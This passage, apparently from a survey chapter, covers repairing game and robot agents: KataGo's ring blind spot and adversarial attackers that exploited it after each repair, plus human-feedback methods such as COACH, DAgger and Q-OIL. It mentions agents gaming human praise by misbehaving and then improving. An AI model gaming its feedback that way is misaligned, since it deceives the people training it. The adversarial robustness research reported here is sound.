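The published settings allow a rough estimate of each repaired scenario's share of the training examples. The main training lasted 600,000 steps and each repair 200,000. If every step adds one record to the store and the algorithm draws from the store evenly, Scenario 1 supplies half of the examples during its own repair, 12.5 per cent during the second repair and 10 per cent during the third. Its success rate falls from 77.6 to 70.4 and then to 69.0 per cent. Between the last two repairs, Scenario 2's share falls from 50 to 10 per cent and its success rate from 60.4 to 49.2 per cent.

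Three repairs in a single order are not much evidence, but the pattern suggests a simple experiment. The engineers could reserve a fixed share of each batch for every scenario already repaired, so that data from the much larger record of the main training would not displace data from those scenarios.

Replaying old experience would not have protected the agent's performance on scenario 2 during the first repair. The agent had not yet trained on that scenario, so the store held no attempts at it, though it may have held some similar moments by chance. The agent's 13.8 per cent success rate on the scenario was a by-product of other training. Replay can protect only what the agent has experienced, which is a reason to test a repaired agent on known failures that have not yet been repaired.

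The researchers also tried scenario 1 without the even split, putting the new experience into the same store as the old and sampling from all of it at random. After 200,000 steps, this agent still did worse in the failed scenario than the one trained with balanced batches. Slower progress would be expected, because by the same rough estimate new experience would have made up only about 14 per cent of its examples on average.

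This comparison shows that balanced sampling helps the agent learn the new scenario, but not how well the old half of each batch protects earlier skills. To measure that, the team would need to repair an agent using new experience alone and see how far its score on the original scenarios fell. The small decline from 90.0 to 88.6 per cent suggests that the protection is good, at least for skills that the store covers well.

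Each repair took three to six hours, compared with 18 to 24 for the full training. That helps a studio whose game keeps changing, and Electronic Arts has adopted the method in the series. But three repairs in a row take 9 to 18 hours, which approaches the time needed for full training. Sestini and colleagues do not compare their final agent with one trained from scratch on the original scenarios plus all three failures. Such an agent would train on all the failures at once, so no repair could undo an earlier one, although the scenarios might still conflict.

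### Teaching KataGo an opening

KataGo, the Go program that loses to opponents amateurs can beat, has a much longer history of repairs. Its creator, David Wu, and other contributors have trained it mainly by self-play, so an opening that it avoids or evaluates wrongly may rarely appear in its training games.

One such opening was the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated corner sequence associated with the professional Mi Yuting. A player who does not know certain unusual moves falls behind. According to *Flying dagger tesujis*, a forum post about the sequence, some of its lines are blind spots even for AI programs that train without help.

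The developers added a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which 5 to 10 per cent of outside data supplied starting positions or "hints". In a hint position, the program must examine a surprising but possibly good move more deeply than it otherwise would. As with the Dota bot's item builds, KataGo still had to find the right moves through self-play.

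The developers hoped that the new networks handled the flying dagger significantly better, but warned that they might still handle it imperfectly. They also thought the networks might be slightly weaker in games against earlier versions, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up in those games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* later listed the flying dagger among the problems that KataGo had solved, while other programs still played some variations badly. This is a judgement by people who know these programs well, not a measured success rate.

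Experts played a larger part in training KataGo on one famous Go problem, number 120 in the collection Igo Hatsuyôron. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's technology blog, describes a special version trained on games of which about 70 per cent started from the problem, mostly at positions within earlier human solutions or the program's own preferred lines. The other 30 per cent were ordinary games, to keep the program effective at normal Go.

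*Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021), a website about the problem, reports that even this specialist played wrong continuations in about half of one series of its games, and that more search did not reliably reduce the errors. People identified the mistakes by hand, which was hard work. After further training on these games, the program played much better, though still not perfectly. The experts' feedback clearly improved the agent's play, but only on one problem that took up most of its training.

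Developers can repair a Go program by writing ordinary code instead of training it further. KataGo used to misread ladders, which are long chases across the board whose outcome depends on stones far away. Its developers wrote code that works out ladders and gave the result to the network as an input feature. This is reliable, but developers must know about the flaw and be able to program the answer.

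### The ring that looks safe

KataGo's best-known flaw has been hard to fix with extra training. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

Sometimes a group of stones forms a ring around enemy stones. KataGo often rates such a ring as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it, a danger an amateur could see by counting the liberties. In games lost this way, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and lowers the estimate only when it is too late, often one move before the capture.

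Wu's explanation is that the network passes information along a group from point to point and can't tell when it has returned to where it started, so it may count the same liberties repeatedly when the group forms a loop. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* adds that overcounting eyes would be especially harmful. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training games, so a network that overcounted a group's eyes would treat the group as almost certainly safe.

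A simple test in *Adversarial Policies* supports the idea that the ring itself matters. Changing a stone or two broke the ring without affecting who was ahead, the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers found this weakness by training another program, the attacker, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse games, but no expert found the weakness by watching it play, and apparently no one exploited it.

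Visits measure how much a program looks ahead. On each visit, the search follows one line of possible moves, and the network usually evaluates a new position at the end of it. With one visit, KataGo plays from the network's output for the current position, while thousands of visits let it check many continuations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that a later version of KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. The original attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

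### Attack and repair

In December 2022 Wu spent several hours choosing ring positions from the attacker's games and making variations of them. For example, he changed a group's number of liberties so that it was safe in one version and in danger in another. Without such contrasts, the network might learn to treat every ring as in danger. About 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games then started from these positions.

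Over the next five months, KataGo learned from this tiny share of practice to defend against the original attack. The attacker lost all 400 games against an updated KataGo that used search to look ahead, and won only 6 per cent of games when KataGo played without search.

The researchers then trained the attacker further, this time against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them along one side of the board instead of in a corner. The new method suited the repaired program's remaining weaknesses, but the attacker's win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

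Meanwhile, people playing KataGo online found other ring positions that it misjudged. Wu added these too, and the share of games with special starting positions grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting versions.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
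| December 2023 | Second retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained ring | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's that should have been dead survives. The mistake unfolds in only a few moves, and more search makes KataGo much less vulnerable to the attack.

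In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the second retrained ring attack to KataGo's training. By May both attacks had almost stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that built larger rings and won more than half its games even at 65,536 visits. Building on an attacker they already had, they used 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), far fewer than the roughly 41,500 used to train that version of KataGo.

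The larger ring also beat versions of KataGo from before the February repair, so the weakness predated the repair. The attacker found it after the repair blocked an easier attack. The goalkeeper's first repair, by contrast, made the agent worse in another situation.

The attacks are simple enough for a person to use. *Positional adversarial training* describes how Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned them from the attackers' games. After more than 20 failed attempts, he beat the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits with the second retrained ring attack. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits on his third try. The extra training had made one kind of ring difficult to use, but an easier kind still worked.

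Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo needed more rounds of this training. They started from the 2022 version and alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. About 18 per cent of KataGo's practice games were against an attacker, many times the share Wu had used.

With modest search, the final version of KataGo almost always beat every earlier attacker. It kept its old defences partly because the training data still included games from every previous round. The last attacker still won 59 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent at 65,536. Another attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

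The extra defensive training also seems to have weakened the agent's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version won 66 per cent of its games against the descendant that had this training. Some of that loss may come from simplifications in the training, so the figure does not measure forgetting alone. Still, it suggests that a repair should be judged on ordinary play as well as on the attacks it stops.

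### Trying a different network

If networks fail on ring positions because of how they pass information across the board, a network with a different design might avoid the problem. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can relate distant points directly.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go at a professional level. An attacker retrained against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, though it plays so weakly that it should have won none. These results make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an agent plays only opponents with its own habits.

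Combining the two designs may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the original attacker than a purely convolutional one. However, KataGo's history shows that success against an old attacker is a poor predictor of success against the next one.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* notes that training on particular blind spots and misjudgements continued through 2025. It warns that a strong network some users had trained privately might lack the latest fixes. Fixes made in one line of training do not carry over to a copy that has branched off.

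An experimental KataGo feature from October 2025 lets an expert correct the program's analysis without changing the network's weights. The release notes for KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe a memory used during analysis. If a user suspects that KataGo is missing a move, they can play further along the line until the program recognises it. When they step back to the earlier position, the search is far more likely to find the move there too.

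In the summer of 2026 KataGo released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements do not show whether the new networks understand rings. The old networks were also strong in ordinary fights but still vulnerable to rings, and the transformer from 2024 lost to an attacker trained specifically against it.

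### Which repairs last?

A flaw is harder to fix with extra training when it can take many forms. A ring of stones may be large or small, in the corner or the centre, with or without an eye, and the stones inside it may be safe or doomed. If rings differed in only ten yes-or-no ways, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds. People who understand liberties can treat all of these as one problem, but KataGo seems to have learned many of them separately, so practice with some kinds did not carry over reliably to the rest.

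Whether the remaining kinds matter depends on the opponent. Suppose a flaw has *N* equally common variants, of which training has repaired *k*. An opponent who stumbles into one at random will find the agent unprepared in a share of cases equal to

(*N* − *k*) / *N*

With 99 of 100 variants repaired, 1 per cent remain. But an opponent who searches for weaknesses needs only the one remaining variant, and can use it in every game. The 99 repairs make that variant harder to find but no less damaging once found.

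The flying dagger also has an immense number of variations, so variety alone cannot explain why its repair has held up better. One likely reason is that it is a real opening, so once KataGo could play it reasonably well, its own games could lead there and provide further practice. Rings almost never arise in normal play, so KataGo would probably see very few without the special starting positions. Mistakes in the flying dagger also usually leave a player only at a disadvantage, whereas losing a huge ring normally loses the game.

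Tseng and colleagues spent hundreds or thousands of GPU-days on each attacker. Nobody seems to have searched the flying dagger as hard, which may also matter. A program trained only to win from the flying dagger might well find lines that KataGo still misplays. The gift repair is uncertain for a similar reason. The old gift attack won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 version, but the researchers started their next attacker from one that built rings, so they did not test how easily a new gift attack could succeed.

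Before releasing a repaired agent, an engineer can partly check whether the repair works beyond its training scenario by testing the agent on variants kept out of the training. If a goalkeeper has practised against a striker who cuts in from the left, the test should include one who cuts in from the right, a faster striker and a different arrangement of defenders. Sestini and colleagues measured each repair on the scenario used to make it. Their scenarios can vary the players' positions and skill, so success requires more than memorising one sequence, but the results do not show how well each repair works outside its scenario.

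For an agent with opponents, the harder test is to let people attack the repaired version again. Players of a football game will do this without being asked. The previous game in the series, EA SPORTS FC 24, had up to 21 million active players a week, many of whom would be glad to find a shot that always scores. Once one of them shares such a shot, a situation that made up a tiny fraction of play can become common within days. The goalkeeper's average over past matches would then be a poor guide to whether the repair was worth making, and how quickly developers could make the next repair would matter more.

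## Can experts correct the agent by rating it or taking over from it?

When a tester finds a shot that beats Electronic Arts' goalkeeper, an engineer has to rebuild the situation before the agent can practise it. Engineers can avoid repeating this work by building an interface once, such as buttons for praise and blame or a joystick that overrides the agent. Experts can then use it to teach the agent without words. The engineer still has to decide how the training algorithm should use each signal. Problems arise with both of the obvious choices, which are to treat praise as reward and a takeover as behaviour to copy.

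### What praise means

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. In the first two rounds, depending on the trainer's group, it walked straight across the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour.

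The first step of that third round was therefore the same for everyone, but its ratings varied with how the dog had behaved earlier. On average, trainers rated the step 9.8 if their dog had been crossing the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

An ordinary reward doesn't work like this, because it scores an action in the same way however the agent behaved yesterday. The trainers were judging whether the dog was doing better or worse than usual. Reinforcement learning has a name for that quantity, the advantage of an action:

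*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual, and *V* is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. For a dog that usually crosses the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. Its advantage falls to 0 once the dog usually takes the detour, and to −4 once the dog usually takes the best route.

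The formula fits the experiment only roughly. It predicts that trainers whose dog kept taking the detour would give it about 0, but they marked it down at least as harshly as trainers whose dog had got worse. The sign of the ratings clearly depended on the dog's past behaviour, while their size matched the formula less closely.

If an algorithm adds up such ratings as rewards, the agent can learn to misbehave for a while and then improve again. Praise fades as the agent improves, so repeating this cycle can bring it more praise than continuing to behave well. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had often seen agents fall into such cycles, much like the bicycle that rode in circles.

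### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around the advantage, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. After a rating *f*, it changes the policy's weights θ by

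Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, ∇π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the change. A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by π stops the actions the agent takes most often from becoming even more likely just because they are rated more often. If people's ratings equal the advantage on average, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

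The researchers tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so by the time a trainer presses a button, the robot has made 6 to 24 more choices. COACH credits each rating to the choice six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the ones before that. With the ordinary buttons, for +1 and −1, the weight halves in under half a second. With a third button, for +4, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one press can reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

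The trainer taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or shuttling between the ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. To teach it to approach the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button once, which reinforced everything the robot had done on the way.

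An earlier algorithm, TAMER, learned the three simplest behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. TAMER treats a rating as a sample of a fixed score for that action in that situation. It learns to predict these scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score.

In one test, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it with a single press. If the rapid presses had taught it to expect a score of 10 for staying still, and it expected 4 for driving forward, a single press worth 1 would lower its estimate for staying still, possibly below 4. With COACH, the same press would have made staying still more likely.

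The robot trials are weak evidence. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, the behaviours were simple, and the engineers had programmed the robot's vision to pick out the colours of the two objects. The trials do show that a rating can be useful or harmful depending on how the algorithm interprets it.

### Which of these two is better?

Asking an expert to compare two recordings removes the question of what counts as usual, because each recording is the standard for the other. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe the standard way of turning such choices into a reward. A neural network gives each moment of a recording a score, and the scores add up to totals *R*₁ and *R*₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first recording is

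*P* = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

If the scores for two behaviours total 3 and 1, the network predicts about an 88 per cent chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made, and the agent then learns from the scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. A correction can train the same network if the engineer treats the corrected behaviour as preferred to the original.

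Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, using 10,000 pieces of each kind, all supplied by a program. A person taking ten seconds per judgement would have needed about 28 hours to produce each set of 10,000. On three of the tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert ones, while on others the agents did much worse than agents trained with the true reward.

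Experts have to make a great many judgements because each contains so little information. The agent can't tell from a bad rating or a lost comparison what it should have done. An expert who takes over the controls shows it what to do instead.

### Why a good copy drifts off the road

The simplest way to use an expert's actions is behavioural cloning, which Brockman tried for creep blocking. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tried it on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The agent kept falling off, and recording more laps by the human expert didn't help. The laps were nearly all alike, so they showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

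The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck pressed against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

A small error rate can therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps in situations the expert visits, and the task lasts 100 steps. If its first error takes it into unfamiliar territory where it does everything wrong, it can expect about 37 bad steps out of 100. Ross and colleagues give a general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, an imitator with error rate ε over *T* steps has an expected cost of at most

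cost of the expert + *T*²ε

Here *T*²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100. A run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway, so this guarantee is empty.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in situations that the agent gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains on the recording.
2. The agent performs the task while the expert gives the action he or she would have taken at each step.
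3. The engineer adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the agent and returns to step 2.

If the resulting agent has error rate ε in the situations it meets itself, the limit becomes

cost of the expert + *uT*ε

plus a constant. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can repair any slip at a cost of 1, the extra term is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation. When a repair costs 10, it is 10. If a single slip can ruin the whole run, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. The two error rates are also not equally easy to reach, since an agent trained with DAgger has to be right 99 per cent of the time in a much messier set of situations.

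The agent trained with DAgger almost never fell off the floating track after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. Each round was one lap with about 1,000 steering decisions, so 15 rounds took about 50 minutes of driving.

DAgger is awkward for a person, who has to keep steering a kart that doesn't respond. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes control only when it seems necessary, and the agent learns to copy what the expert does while in control. Most of the recent work on robots collects corrections this way, but much of it no longer trains the agent to copy them.

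### Robots that learn with someone at the controls

An agent that only copies corrections cannot learn that the expert is slow or clumsy. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that also gives the robot a reward. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and about five minutes of data collection for an image classifier that recognises success. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The system adds the operator's actions to the robot's stored experience. The robot learns from this experience by reinforcement learning, so it can keep the actions that helped and drop the rest.

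For comparison, the researchers trained HG-DAgger with the same number of practice runs and about as many interventions. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts for five of their tasks.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
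| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt on its pulleys with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across the ten tasks on which people corrected both systems, the average success rate was 54 per cent for HG-DAgger and 100 per cent for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL was also faster. Training time is a fair measure of human effort because someone has to supervise throughout, though the operator intervened less as the robot improved.

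Only HIL-SERL also learned from success and failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each system used its corrections. A separate test shows that the corrections mattered. Without them, but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so, HIL-SERL inserted the memory card 48 per cent of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel.

Operators can also correct too much. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that complete the task for the robot, especially early in training. The robot then overestimates its chances of succeeding from where it was, because it doesn't account for the operator's help.

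Similar methods now improve much larger models. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written command into a robot's movements. After the system had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the company let it practise particular jobs, with experts taking over by remote control to correct mistakes.

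The engineers trained a second network to predict how long the robot would take to succeed, and used its predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which in COACH comes from a person's rating. The robot trained on both good and bad actions, with an extra input labeling each one, and this input is set to "good" when the robot is working. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, the whole method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the experts' corrections and how much from the robot's own practice.

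### How good are the corrections?

Researchers often test these methods with programs that stand in for people, based on guesses about when people intervene and how well they then act. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked these guesses against real behaviour. Eight people used to controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 training runs lasted about 200,000 steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

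To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a strong reference agent for each task and used its value estimates. They scored each action by the ratio

steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

so that 1 is perfect. The average was 1.91 for human demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. If the best action would have finished the job in 3 steps, a typical correction would have left between 9 and 10.

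The results were similar for whole takeovers. In 83 per cent of them the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference agent would have, and in 30 per cent it ended up further away. People did improve on the robot's own choice more often than not, but only in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

By the end of training, the robot's policy preferred different actions from the ones its supervisor had shown it, and the reference agent valued the policy's actions more highly. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is largely because a task has several solutions. A person may grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right.

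That explanation also gives some reason to doubt the scores, because the reference agent may undervalue a good method it never learned. But the same bias would affect human demonstrations, which scored much better than corrections, so the gap between 1.91 and 3.16 needs another explanation. A likely one is that a demonstrator starts from a normal position with a plan, while a supervisor has to take over a half-finished movement at short notice.

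People also took over at different times than most simulated supervisors do. They stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, rather than in response to single bad actions. A rule based on lack of progress predicted interventions better than one based on bad actions, though only 17.5 per cent of the moments it picked out were real interventions. *GAINS* (2026) reports that takeover signals are often late and inconsistent when a robot makes many decisions a second. An algorithm that treats the action just before a takeover as the mistake will often pick the wrong action.

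### Corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus *b* for each step a person is in control. The bonus draws the robot towards what the person did, and it has less effect as interventions become rarer, until only the real reward counts.

A plain bonus would create a new version of the fading-praise problem. The person takes over when the robot is stuck, so getting stuck would lead to the bonus. In the simulated tasks *b* was 0.025, and if success earns 1, then 40 steps of being rescued would be worth as much as finishing the job. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two sets of value estimates:

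*Q*_task(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ*Q*_task(*s′*, *a′*)

*Q*_hint(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *b* + γ*Q*_task(*s′*, *a′*)

The robot chooses its actions using *Q*_hint, which includes the bonus only for the step on which the person acted. *Q*_hint takes the value of all later steps from *Q*_task, which contains no bonuses, so the steps that got the robot into trouble gain nothing from it. When the researchers used a single set of estimates instead, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

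Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on imperfect corrections, and HIL-SERL's method failed to learn in the time allowed. On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than that of competing methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model on two tasks that use a pair of arms, and compared it with the same method without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the version without the bonus never succeeded. In pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other version in 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One person supervised the training on the single real arm,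 so those trials show little about how much the results depend on the supervisor.

### When is copying good enough?

Copying an expert's corrections works well when the corrections are excellent. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of a simulated supervisor. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, was competitive with Q-OIL when the supervisor always succeeded, but fell further behind as the supervisor got worse. To decide whether to copy an expert, an engineer could measure how often the expert succeeds from the positions the robot gets into, which is a better guide than the expert's reputation.

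Copying an expert's corrections can also make a good agent worse. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started with a robot that plugged in a phone charger in 90 per cent of attempts. After DAgger training on an operator's corrections, it succeeded in 63 per cent. The paper's own method raised the rate to 100 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues found that corrections were much more consistent in some of the arm's joints than in others, with about a threefold difference in spread. BEE learns to predict both the correction and its spread σ for each joint, and limits the average of

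(robot's action − predicted correction)² / σ²

over the joints. A deviation in the most consistent joint counts about nine times as much as an equal one in the least consistent. Where operators agree, the robot stays close to them, and elsewhere it is freer to follow the reward. Across four tasks, one of them simulated, BEE raised the average success rate from 39 to 91 per cent. Each real task took 90 practice runs, and since a full run lasts 30 to 60 seconds, that is at most an hour and a half of movement, not counting resets.

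HIL-SERL scored zero on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, although Luo and colleagues had reported 100 per cent success on all of theirs. HIL-SERL was learning from scratch, on tasks lasting up to a minute, while BEE was adjusting a robot already trained on hundreds of demonstrations. A figure such as "two hours of training" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting point and the length of the task. Results also depend on who runs the comparison, because researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

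Programs can do some of the supervisor's work. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a robot chooses between its own policy and two automatic helpers. One steers it back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other is a program that assembles simple movements for the task. At intervals the robot has to work without help, which shows how far it has progressed. Over five real tasks, it reached an average success rate of 89.7 per cent with people in control for 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent and 54 per cent for HIL-SERL. People do much of their work in advance, when they record the demonstrations and build the helpers, and a helper can help only with problems that somebody foresaw.

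### Too fast or too hard to take over

Luo and colleagues trained a robot to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The stroke was too fast for anyone to correct, so they gave the robot 30 demonstrations and no live corrections. After 75 minutes of practice it succeeded every time, while a robot trained only to copy 50 demonstrations succeeded 8 per cent of the time. They also used no takeovers when they trained a robot to flip an object in a pan. Some tasks are thus too fast for live correction, but people can still teach them by demonstration if the robot then improves by practising with a reward.

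Human reaction time gives a rough idea of when takeovers stop being useful. In the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds a person needs to react, GT Sophy makes 2 to 8 decisions, and a car at 200 kilometres an hour travels 11 to 44 metres. An instructor could still take over before a corner, but hardly during a slide. The agent that controlled the plasma in Lausanne would make 2,000 to 8,000 decisions in that time. An expert couldn't demonstrate the task either, because no one could set all the coil voltages by hand at any speed.

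The controls can limit what an expert can demonstrate, even in slow tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues removed hand rotation from the robot's controls in most of their human trials because it made steering too difficult. An expert using such a joystick can't show the robot a movement that requires twisting the wrist, even if they can do it well by hand.

Experts don't need to be fast or dexterous to rate or compare an agent's attempts. A physicist who could never control a plasma can watch recordings of two plasmas and say which was steadier, and a Jenga player can watch the whip in slow motion. This works as long as the expert can recognise the better result, which becomes doubtful when the agent is more skilled than the expert.

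## How much does expert feedback add to self-play and computing power?

Expert feedback takes people's time, and the agent usually needs more training afterwards. A team could instead spend the same money on more self-play. The better choice depends on how much of an agent's skill comes from what people tell it, and researchers disagree about that.

### Two views of human knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a task into a program, which always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton singles out search and learning as general methods because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

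The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game. A similar shift happened in Go about 20 years later. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use them. Berner and colleagues explain that it used search during training to produce better games to learn from, so its examples came from computation instead of human players.

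Sutton argues that working on human knowledge takes time away from working on computation, and that methods full of human knowledge tend to be complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He doesn't claim that the two have to conflict.

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people are part of reinforcement learning from start to finish. Someone has to decide what the agent observes, what it can do and what earns reward. If the agent has too many possible actions, it learns slowly, and if it has too few, the best behaviour may be impossible. People also have to judge whether the trained agent is good enough to use. Taylor thinks current methods can solve real-world problems only with close human involvement, often from an expert in the task.

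These views conflict less than they seem to. Sutton objects to building in solutions, while much of Taylor's argument is about defining the problem. Even AlphaGo Zero needed people to give it the rules of Go. The disagreement is over help that falls between defining the problem and building in the solution, such as rewards for intermediate progress, or inputs that a better learner could work out for itself.

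OpenAI Five contained a lot of both. It can't refute Taylor, who explicitly leaves out games, but it shows how much people contributed even with a simulator and a clear definition of winning.

### What people built into OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played five-on-five Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 characters. It lost two games to professionals in August 2018, then beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. OpenAI credited the improvement to one major change, training with eight times as much computation, and wrote that scale was the fundamental improvement the problem needed. OpenAI's explanation sounds like Sutton's lesson, but the agent also depended on a good deal of human knowledge.

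The team wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, from its members' familiarity with the game, and barely changed it afterwards. Winning was worth 5 and losing a character cost 1. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, which looks odd next to the reward for winning. However, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour a barracks was worth

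6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3

Without this reduction, training would have concentrated on the end of the game, when characters are powerful and rewards come quickly.

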